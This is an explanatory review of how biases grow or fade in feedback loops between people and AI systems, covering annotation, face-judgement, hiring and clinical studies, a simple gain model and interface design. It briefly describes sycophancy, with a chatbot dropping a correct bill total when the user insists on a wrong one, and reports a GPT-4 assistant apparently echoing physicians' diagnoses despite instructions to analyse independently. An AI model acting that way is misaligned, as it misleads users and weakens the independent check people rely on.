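# How early biases grow or fade when people and AI systems learn from each other

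## What a feedback loop between a person and an AI system is

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes its later input. A person and an AI system form one whenever each works from what the other has produced. For example, a person reads a chatbot's answer and bases the next question on it, or a company trains the next version of a model on people's reactions to the current one. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, news or products a person sees, also form these loops, and systems that advise doctors or lenders can too. Feedback loops matter for accuracy because an error that enters the loop can return as input. The error may grow, level off or die out, depending on what the people and the model do with it on each pass.

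### One label, followed through the loop

Text labelling is a simple case. To find out what people talked about in recorded conversations, researchers can hire annotators to tag each excerpt with themes from a fixed list. They can also have a language model suggest tags for the annotators to review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this second arrangement with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID vaccination, with 20 possible tags. Five people judged each excerpt, and a tag counted as correct if at least three chose it.

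One of the tags for possible reasons to get vaccinated is "Basing decisions on data". If GPT-4 first suggests it for an excerpt, three annotators who might not have thought of it themselves may find it plausible and keep it, and the tag then enters the dataset as the right answer for that excerpt. Annotators who worked without suggestions put this tag on 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text put it on 19. Across all tags, a majority of unassisted annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions, and a majority of those who had seen the suggestions agreed with 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

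GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.47 when graded against the unassisted labels. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels people produced while looking at GPT-4's suggestions. Someone who saw only the second score would probably conclude that the model was ready for wider use, and might train its successor on the new labels. The successor would then propose "Basing decisions on data" more often, to annotators inclined to accept it. Schroeder and colleagues did not train a successor, so their figures cover only the human half of the loop.

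The evidence does not show that the annotators were careless. They spent longer per excerpt with suggestions than without (66 to 79 seconds against 54, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference), and they did no worse on questions that checked basic understanding. GPT-4 may even have applied some tags more accurately than they did. But the assisted dataset does not record the annotators' independent judgement, meaning what a person decides on a case before seeing the AI's answer to it, so the jump from 4 to 19 is visible only by comparison with the separate control group.

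Stored reactions to AI advice lose information in medicine too. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, imagine three clinicians who get the same AI recommendation to start a patient on a heart-failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. An early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A system that learns naively from the record counts two responses for the drug and one against, although only the internist's is reliable evidence about it. If 35 of 50 clinicians did what the nurse practitioner did, the system would stop recommending the drug even though it was the right treatment.

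### Bias, random error and the habits that feed them

Bias means a systematic error in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes it from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a bias, while one that reads a kilo heavy on some mornings and a kilo light on others has random error. This matters for feedback loops because pooling thousands of labels cancels most of their random error but none of their bias, so a model trained on the pooled labels picks up the bias.

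Any claim of bias needs a reference to measure from, as Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias*. In the tagging experiment, the reference is the unassisted majority, and 15 extra tags on one theme are a shift in one direction relative to it. Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the unassisted majority was right, which is hard to settle for a subjective task.

Selection bias is error caused by observing cases, answers or people that do not represent the whole group. For example, a study of what makes software startups succeed has selection bias if it looks only at companies still in business, because the failed ones may have had the same strengths.

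Other biases come from how people handle a suggestion. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or suggestion on later judgement. A buyer who first hears a price of $500,000 for a house will tend to value it higher than one who first hears $300,000, because people adjust too little from the anchor. Automation bias means accepting an automated suggestion without adequate checking, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a closed road despite a sign marking the closure. The two biases can leave identical records but need different remedies, because an anchored reviewer does check the case but starts from the suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues use anchoring to explain why people confirm plausible labels, and the time their annotators took fits that explanation better than it fits blind acceptance.

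Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, or give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. In one experiment, people trying to discover the rule behind a set of number triples overwhelmingly tested triples that fitted their guess. For example, someone who suspected the rule was "even numbers rising by two" would try 4, 6, 8 rather than 1, 2, 3.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, for instance when a chatbot adds up a bill correctly and then abandons the right total because the user insists on a wrong one. A sycophantic model is a bad match for a user with confirmation bias, because the user asks leading questions and the model gives the answers those questions suggest.

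### Conversation loops and retraining loops

A conversation loop runs within one exchange or a series of them, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. Maghool and Ceravolo give a hypothetical example. A user asks a chatbot whether immigrants are taking jobs from locals, and the chatbot replies that many people believe so. The user takes this as agreement and concludes that immigration should be reduced. The chatbot answers that people often suggest this as a way to protect local employment. The model hasn't changed, but the conversation has become more one-sided, and the model bases its next answer on that conversation.

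Here the user's belief and the stored text both carry the bias forward. The belief outlasts the session. The stored text consists of the conversation so far and, in products with a memory feature, notes about the user that the software brings into later sessions. The loop can repeat every few seconds within a chat, and through memory it repeats each time the user comes back. Starting a new chat with memory off removes the stored text but not the belief, so the user may well begin with the same leading question.

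In a retraining loop, people's reactions or decisions become training data for the next version of the system. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in recommender systems, where users' choices train the system, the system influences their next choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. The training data carry the bias, and the cycle repeats only when the developer retrains the system. Outsiders do not know how often platforms do that. A retraining loop is usually slower than a conversation loop, but it affects more people, because a bias that starts with some users ends up in a model that everyone uses.

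The two also connect. After a chatbot convinces a user of something, the user may press the thumbs-up button, and the developer may train on that rating.

European law mainly covers the slower kind of loop. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) describes feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". It requires developers to eliminate or reduce that risk in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. On a plain reading, this requirement doesn't cover a chatbot with fixed weights that reinforces one user's opinion.

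### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops more finely, by the part of the system that a decision changes. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use the same five types in their review of the field:

- Sampling loop: the decision changes who turns up next. Speech assistants work less well for non-native speakers, some of those speakers stop using them, and the developer then collects even less of their speech.
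- Individual loop: the decision changes the person. A news recommender promotes one kind of article and shifts the reader's opinion.
- Feature loop: the decision changes what the system measures about the person. A lender grants a loan, the borrower repays it, and the borrower's credit score rises.
- Machine-learning model loop: the decision determines which cases enter the training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, the problem of selective labels.
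- Outcome loop: the decision changes the result that the system was predicting. A lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Most conversation loops are individual loops in this scheme. Retraining loops usually belong to the machine-learning model type, which Stoecker and colleagues focus on. The tagging case looks closer to an outcome loop, since GPT-4's suggestion altered the label itself before anyone recorded it. Several types can run at once, and lending can involve all five. This is one reason fixing only one type may help less than expected.

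### The arithmetic of a loop

A very simple model captures most of what can happen to a bias over repeated rounds:

next bias = *g* × present bias + *s*

Here *g*, the gain, is the factor by which each full round multiplies the existing bias. The constant *s*, the push, is the new bias added every round regardless of how much is already there, for example by a form that always lists the same answer first. Bias and push are in the same units, such as percentage points by which people overestimate something.

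Suppose *g* = 0.5 and *s* = 2 points. Starting from zero, the bias rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 points over the first four rounds and eventually settles at 4. At that level, the loop halves the bias to 2 and the push adds 2 back. Starting from 10 points, the bias falls to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 and also settles at 4. In general, for any *g* between 0 and 1, the bias settles at *s* / (1 − *g*). So when the gain is below 1, the effect of the early bias fades, and correcting it at the start helps only temporarily. Lowering the final level requires reducing the push or the gain.

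Now suppose *g* = 1.2 and there is no push. One point of bias becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten rounds about 6.2. A starting bias of half a point would grow to about 3.1. When the gain is above 1, the early bias matters permanently, since every later bias is a multiple of it. When the gain is exactly 1 and there is no push, the bias stays the same.

Growth in a real loop has limits. A share of labels cannot exceed 100%, and a person who is already certain cannot become much more so. Pagan and colleagues point out that this kind of saturation can make a self-reinforcing loop settle. It may settle in a bad state, such as lock-in, where a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

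Their simulations of a recommender system with 1,000 users show several of these outcomes. In one, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected the estimate, and the bias fell to about zero. In another, the predictions began unbiased, but each recommendation raised the chance of a click and each omission lowered it. The predictions drifted until they were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, and stayed there. In a third, recommendations changed the users' own interests, and the two groups moved towards opposite ends of the scale. The simulated users are based on assumptions, and real people may react less neatly, but the results show that a loop can reduce a bias as well as enlarge it.

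The gain of a round is the model's gain multiplied by the people's gain. Suppose a model trained on labels with 1 point of bias produces suggestions with 1.5 points, and reviewers adopt 60% of the bias they see. The model's step is an example of bias amplification, meaning that a step's output is more biased than its input. But the gain of the whole round is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the bias shrinks. If the reviewers adopt 80%, the gain is 1.2 and the bias grows. Evidence that a model amplifies bias therefore does not establish that the whole loop does.

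The people's part varies with who is reviewing. In the tagging experiment, where crowdworkers did an ambiguous task, an unassisted majority had rejected 60% of GPT-4's proposals. Assuming the tags that people already agreed with stayed in place, a majority that saw the proposals accepted roughly 70 to 80% of those the unassisted majority had rejected. In a lab study of 18 clinicians, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), participants mostly recognised when a pre-filled label was wrong, which lowers the gain. They also took less initiative in adding their own labels, so the model's omissions were more likely to go uncorrected than its wrong labels.

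*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives upper bounds on how far bias can grow when developers retrain a model on data that include its own past outputs. The bounds depend on calibration, roughly whether the model gives each answer about as often as it appears in the data. If 60% of the training labels for an ambiguous kind of image are "cook", a model that always picks the most likely label will label every such image "cook", and the next dataset will contain a larger share of "cook" labels. A model that gives the label about 60% of the time passes on the bias without increasing it. Experiments on image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling support the prediction that this sampling-like behaviour makes the loop more stable. Retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying a bias, so a rising quality score is not evidence that *g* is below 1.

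The size of *g* in any given loop has to be measured, which is hard. An experimenter can measure the human step and the model step separately and then combine them, as an experiment on judging emotions in faces has done. In a deployed system, measuring it requires a record, for every round, of what the system suggested, how people reacted and how the developer retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues call for such data, but researchers usually have people's choices without the recommendations that preceded them. Repeated rounds are rare even in studies of remedies. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias in a system that kept retraining.

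## How a model enlarges a human bias and passes it back

A bias can grow both when a model learns from people's answers and when people learn from the model's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured both steps in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The main experiment used a task so simple that the researchers always knew the right answer.

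Fifty people each viewed 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of the same man or woman's sad and happy expressions. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points.

The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image-recognition model, on those 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them sad, it classified 65% as more sad. The bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. The network could do the task accurately, since it got 96% of arrays right when the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead.

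Then 50 new people worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. For another 300 arrays they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed with them. The most important result is that their first answers also shifted, which can't be explained by deferring to the network because they gave those answers before seeing the network's. On average, 56.3% of first answers were "more sad". The share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

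The network multiplied the bias by about 5. The new participants took up about 40% of the network's bias on average, and about 75% by the last block. Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of the gain for the whole pass, which is about 2 using the average and nearly 4 using the last block.

Without the network, the bias faded. The first 50 people said "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% after that. The later participants also began with a small bias and lost it during solo practice. So most of the bias the network learned came from people new to the task, and the network then brought the bias back in people who had already lost it.

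### Why noisy labels make a small bias grow

According to Glickman and Sharot, the model enlarges the bias because the labels contain noise, meaning random error. In the extreme case, the labels have nothing to do with the faces, so looking at the pictures is useless, but 53% of the labels happen to be "more sad". A model that always answers "more sad" will match 53% of the labels, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time will match only 50.2% (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47). Training for accuracy therefore favours the constant answer, which increases the bias from 3 points above an even split to 50.

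The researchers tested this by training the same network on four sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy on new arrays | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
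| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets have the same bias but different amounts of random noise. The bias stayed at 3 points when there was almost no noise and rose to the maximum when there was only noise.

The participants' answers fall in between, and a made-up example shows how a model can amplify the bias in them. Suppose that out of 100 arrays, 40 are plainly sad, and people label them "more sad" 80% of the time. Another 40 are plainly happy, and people label them "more sad" 20% of the time. The remaining 20 are close calls, half of them truly sad, and people label those "more sad" 65% of the time. In total, people answer "more sad" 32 + 8 + 13 = 53 times, though only 50 arrays are truly sad. A model that learns the most common answer for each kind of array labels all 40 plainly sad arrays and all 20 close calls "more sad", and none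 of the plainly happy ones, for a total of 60. The bias grows from 3 points to 10 because the model labels every close call "more sad", while people did so 65% of the time.

In this example the model is also more accurate than the people, getting 90 arrays right to their 74, because it doesn't repeat their random mistakes on the plain cases. The real network had a smaller advantage of the same kind, with 66% accuracy against 63% for people. This makes the bias awkward to deal with, because a participant who concluded that the network was slightly better at the task would have been right. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from it could then be rational.

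Sampling would avoid the amplification here, as in *Data Feedback Loops*, but a model that labeled only 65% of the close calls "more sad" would match fewer of the annotators' labels. The mechanism also suggests that amplification will be worse in tasks where annotators often disagree, such as tagging conversations with themes, than in tasks where nearly everyone gives the right answer.

It is less clear how far this explanation applies to large language models, which learn from many kinds of text instead of a column of labels. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that these models amplify human bias and transmit it back to people, but their paper is a commentary, and noisy labels are only one way this could happen. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes another. Language models learn from scientific papers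 that describe people as biased, for example as giving losses more weight than gains, and may answer in the way those papers describe, so a study documenting a bias could help produce it. The paper also suggests that models may copy a human bias mainly when doing so has little downside for them, which would make the amount of bias depend on the stakes of the question.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so it is unknown whether the bias in the face experiment would have kept growing. They measured bias passing from people to a model to other people, and the "snowball effect" in their abstract extrapolates from that. A gain of 2 on one pass doesn't imply a gain of 2 on the next, even well below the ceiling of 50 points. If working with a consistent network also made people's answers more consistent, the next set of labels would have less noise,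 and the next network might amplify the bias less.

### The AI's answers and the "AI" label

People also learn from each other, so Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with humans in place of the network. Fifty people watched 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays each. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then did the task while seeing those answers, and the share of "more sad" responses in their independent judgements rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

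Two more groups of 50 saw answers labeled with the wrong source. One group worked with the network but believed its answers came from another participant. The other saw human answers and believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Shift in independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
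| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

When people believed an answer came from an AI, they switched to the network's answers about twice as often and to the human answers nearly three times as often. The actual source seems to have mattered more than the label for what people carried over to the next array. Even when labelled as human, the network's answers shifted people's independent judgement more than human answers did, though the label also made some difference as the blocks went on.

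One reason is that the network had more bias to pass on, 15 points against about 5 for people. If people had adopted 40% of other people's bias, as they did with the network's, their judgement would have shifted by about 2 points. The experiment can't rule out a shift of that size, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 3 points. So the human chain didn't enlarge the bias, but it is weak evidence that people resist a biased human better than an equally biased AI. The network's answers were probably also easier to learn from because they were more consistent. A single person's answers contain a lot of random error, which hides any bias in them.

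Groups of people can amplify a bias too, as we would expect if consistency matters. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues asked 2,400 people to judge whether a display contained more green or more blue dots. Some of them earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which tempted them to see more of it. People with this bonus who worked alone chose the rewarded colour 56.2% of the time, compared with an unbiased rate of 50%. Others saw how many of eight earlier participants with the same incentive had chosen the majority answer, and they chose the rewarded colour 61.8% of the time. They were also more accurate, with 64.6% of answers correct against 60.8%. A count of eight opinions works rather like the network, because it cancels some random error and keeps the shared bias. Amplification therefore doesn't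 require AI, though AI makes consistent answers very easy to get.

The "AI" label doesn't always matter either. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants sorted faces into real and synthetic with guidance that supposedly came from humans or an AI. They were equally accurate with both and followed both to a similar degree. But people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse at the task, so those attitudes may matter more than the label.

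### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot left out the model's learning step and tested how people responded to different kinds of error. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One always gave the correct percentage. One was biased, overestimating by 25 points on average. One was noisy, erring in both directions, and its errors were about as large on average as the biased algorithm's. The researchers wrote all three by hand, so none of the bias came from people.

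Participants could not copy the algorithm's answer, because on each trial they saw it only after giving their own estimate and deciding how much weight to put on the algorithm's. Even so, their average overestimate was 2.7 points when they worked with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points alone. With the noisy algorithm it was 1.2 points, not significantly different from working alone. The two algorithms were equally far off on average, so the consistent direction of the biased algorithm's errors, rather than their size, pulled people's estimates to one side.

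The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again on estimates they gave before seeing its answer. Both effects grew with exposure. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, and the bias it induced averaged 5 points and rose by about a point per block. Another 50 worked with only the accurate one, and their error fell by 3.6 points on average. People seem to pick up biases and skills from an AI in the same way, which is an argument for fixing the AI's errors rather than simply telling people to ignore it.

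People adopted about 8% of the biased algorithm's 25-point error in the main experiment and about 20% in the longer follow-up, much less than in the face experiment, where participants adopted about 40% of the network's bias. An algorithm that is 25 points too high may be easier to distrust than one that is wrong mainly on close calls.

Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, and rated the influence of the biased and noisy ones about the same. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased algorithm changed their judgements as much as the accurate one did. Because the biased algorithm shifted judgements in one direction and the accurate one reduced average error, comparing them requires a common scale. The researchers tried two scales and got the same result. The comparison with the noisy algorithm is probably safer. The biased algorithm shifted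 people's estimates and the noisy one didn't, but people could not tell the difference.

### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion (version 2.1), a publicly available image generator. The researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, and 85 of 100 pictures showed White men. Glickman and Sharot cite US figures showing that only 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

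Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then viewed 100 screens, each showing three generated pictures for 1.5 seconds, and then repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that viewed abstract fractal patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Each group had 50 people.

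Seeing skewed pictures for a few minutes changed what people answered right afterwards, but it is less clear how much of the change was a new belief about financial managers. The researchers told participants that the pictures showed financial managers and then asked about financial managers, so some people may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. The control group also saw no people. A group that saw ordinary photographs with the same share of White men would have shown whether it matters that the pictures came from an AI. Without such a group, the experiment is evidence about skewed pictures, and AI is relevant because it can produce them in enormous numbers.

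### Errors that outlast the AI

Participants in the face and dots experiments saw the AI's answers throughout. An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), looked at what happens when the AI is no longer there. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled the samples "positive" or "negative" and was right five times out of six. But it was always wrong on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which unaided people found fairly easy.

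In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten tricky samples, while students without it misclassified 0.7. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase without the AI. People who had worked with the AI got 35% of the tricky samples wrong while using it and 18% wrong after it was removed. People who never used it got 5 to 6% wrong in both phases. The bias also spread to samples with exactly half dark and half light cells, which have no correct answer and had never been labelled by the AI. People who had worked with the AI put 2.9 out of five of these in the category that its error favoured, compared with 2.2 for the others.

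Doing the task alone first did not protect people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, which had 197 participants, although the researchers had hoped it would. People who started alone got 7% of the tricky samples wrong, then 37% when they worked with the AI. Those who started with the AI also got 37% wrong, and still got 33% wrong when they later worked without it. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so many of those who followed it probably knew it could be wrong.

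People may have kept making errors after the AI was removed because they had learned a slightly wrong rule from it, or because they had stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. The answers on the half-and-half samples favour the first explanation, because inattention alone would not push people in the AI's direction. Vicente and Matute describe the effect as long-term, but their data don't show this, because the phase without the AI came in the same session. Nobody has shown with this design that the errors last until the next day.

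The same researchers found the basic result again in later work. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, students who got no warning misclassified 29% of the tricky samples with the AI and 19% after it was removed. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% with the AI and 7% afterward, though the later difference between the groups (19% versus 7%) was not statistically significant on its own. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased also reduced errors. In a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who never had the AI.

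### Biased advice about people

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested the human step with social stereotypes in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to fit their first impression of a face. Without recommendations, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. In the first two experiments, recommendations that fitted the stereotypes increased this bias, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. The pattern also appeared when the language model GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short written descriptions.

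In the second experiment, the bias in people's choices was 46% as large as the bias in the recommendations when the recommendations fitted stereotypes, and 29% as large when they contradicted them. Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily. Part of the gap comes from the measure, because people already leaned towards the stereotypes before getting any advice, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. Better evidence for the conclusion is that people were less willing to accept recommendations that contradicted male stereotypes, although for women's faces it made no difference whether the recommendations fitted the stereotypes.

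In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four candidates had similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. Everyone did the first round without AI and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés.

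For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose more White than non-White candidates in 49% of rounds. This rose to 75% with an AI that moderately favoured White candidates and 90% with one that recommended only White candidates. When the AI favoured non-White candidates to the same degrees, the share fell to 25% and 9%. The AI that moderately favoured White candidates did so in 74% of its recommendations, so people reproduced its bias almost exactly but didn't enlarge it. People who rated the recommendations as poor were also influenced by them.

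Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings Institution article, present these results as a serious threat to people's ability to decide for themselves. The 90% is the share of rounds in which people chose a White majority. The analysis left out rounds in which someone picked the decoy, so every choice that counted was two candidates from one group and one from the other. This means that about 63% of the chosen candidates were White, compared with 50% without AI. That is far below 90%, but it is still a large amount of discrimination if it happens across thousands of applications.

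The candidates were also about equally good, so participants had little besides the recommendation on which to base a choice. Using it to break a tie is not an obvious mistake in a single round, and the harm appears only when ties are repeatedly broken the same way. Participants would probably have been more likely to reject the AI's advice if it had favoured a clearly worse candidate. Like the experiments with character traits, this one measured choices while the advice was on the screen. Participants did no final round without the AI, so the results show that people follow a biased AI, but not whether they learn from it.

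Recruiters at work may behave differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that human recruiters produced fairer lists by gender than the AI did alone. More deliberation by the recruiters was associated with fairer results. The study examined a different bias in a different setting, but time could partly explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues gave the participants who matched the simulated AI so closely about a minute for each qualified résumé, because real screening is often that fast.

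## How the interface steers judgement of an AI suggestion

In the résumé experiment, the researchers chose how much time participants had and what the AI's recommendations looked like. People who build AI products make similar choices. They also decide whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own, whether the AI gives an answer or only evidence, how much work a correction takes, and which suggestions to leave out. These choices don't change the model, but they can change how much of its bias people take up, and they determine what goes into the record that a later model may learn from.

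### Who answers first

In a one-step workflow, a person sees the case and the AI's answer together and then decides. The record contains one answer, which looks the same whether the person agreed with the AI or deferred to it. In a two-step workflow, the person commits to an answer, sees the AI's, and can then revise. This also records the person's independent judgement, and some researchers have proposed it as a way to make people think before they defer.

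In probably the best recent trial of consultation order among professionals, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) randomised 70 US physicians, in small groups, to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion of up to six written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −2 to 8 points). The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. That difference was significant, but it was one of several secondary outcomes.

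Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored before consulting the AI, so the AI helped. But the AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, so physicians who saw its answer early usually saw a good answer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the order affects physicians when the AI is wrong.

More surprisingly, the physicians' answers also appeared to influence the AI's. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Having physicians answer first kept them from seeing the AI's opinion beforehand, but it also meant that the AI's second opinion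 partly repeated theirs.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the order with an AI that was wrong more often. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was wrong about four of the students, so its accuracy was 73%, only a little better than the 67% that people in the two-step group achieved with their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, those people changed their answer 35% of the time, about as often as participants in the face experiment did.

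In a study by Spillner and colleagues, committing to an answer first raised people's odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by about 58%, which would turn an acceptance rate of 40% into one of about 51%. In their abstract, they report only that they found no evidence of a reduction, and I am inclined to rely on that more cautious wording.

Participants saw only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and had nothing at stake. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's view, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

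Spillner and colleagues cite earlier experiments with contrasting results. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they gave their own judgement before seeing its suggestion. In two others, a two-step workflow improved decisions or reduced overreliance, but the one-step workflow used for comparison also showed an explanation, which may account for some of the difference. Overall, committing to an answer first makes independent judgement visible but doesn't reliably preserve it in the final answer.

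*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts who judged pathology images before and after seeing AI advice gave the advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. At that weight, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle near 30%. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good independent estimates usually beats either one, but it also carries about half of any error in the AI's estimate into the expert's final answer. The advice shifted experts' estimates more under time pressure.

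Time pressure also affects whether early access to AI helps. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents about a contaminated town and write a reasoned decision. Participants could use a chatbot during the first third of the task, throughout, during the last third, or not at all. With 10 minutes for the task, people with early access scored 3.8 on average and people with late access scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people with early access scored 4.5 while those with late access scored 5.8. The reversal was statistically significant, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not.

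Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot near the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, while making about as many arguments. So getting access to an AI late can weaken a bias that someone has developed alone. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it, so they would presumably find its mistakes harder to catch.

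A more drastic option is to collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that, in a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, this worked better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people did no better than chance.

### An answer or only the evidence

An AI can also help without recommending anything. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some participants saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without additional material. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation, and a control group worked without AI. The recommendations were right 70% of the time.

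Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things that an accuracy score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The decision threshold is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. As an invented example, suppose an investigator checks 200 files, of which 100 really match a suspect:

| | Matches found | Matches missed | False matches | Total errors | Files marked as matches |
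|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a recommendation | 69 | 31 | 16 | 47 | 85 |
| With a recommendation | 84 | 16 | 31 | 47 | 115 |

Accuracy is 76.5% in both rows. The standard formulas use the hit rate *H* (the share of real matches found) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of non-matches marked as matches):

sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

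*Z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Without a recommendation, *H* is 69% and *F* is 16%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a threshold of 0.25. With a recommendation, the sensitivity is still 1.5 but the threshold falls to −0.25. The investigator can tell matches from non-matches as well as before, but accepts weaker evidence of a match.

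Someone who monitored only accuracy would notice no change. But the records would contain 115 matches instead of 85, when the true number is 100, so the bias would have changed direction. A model trained on those records could learn to find too many matches instead of too few.

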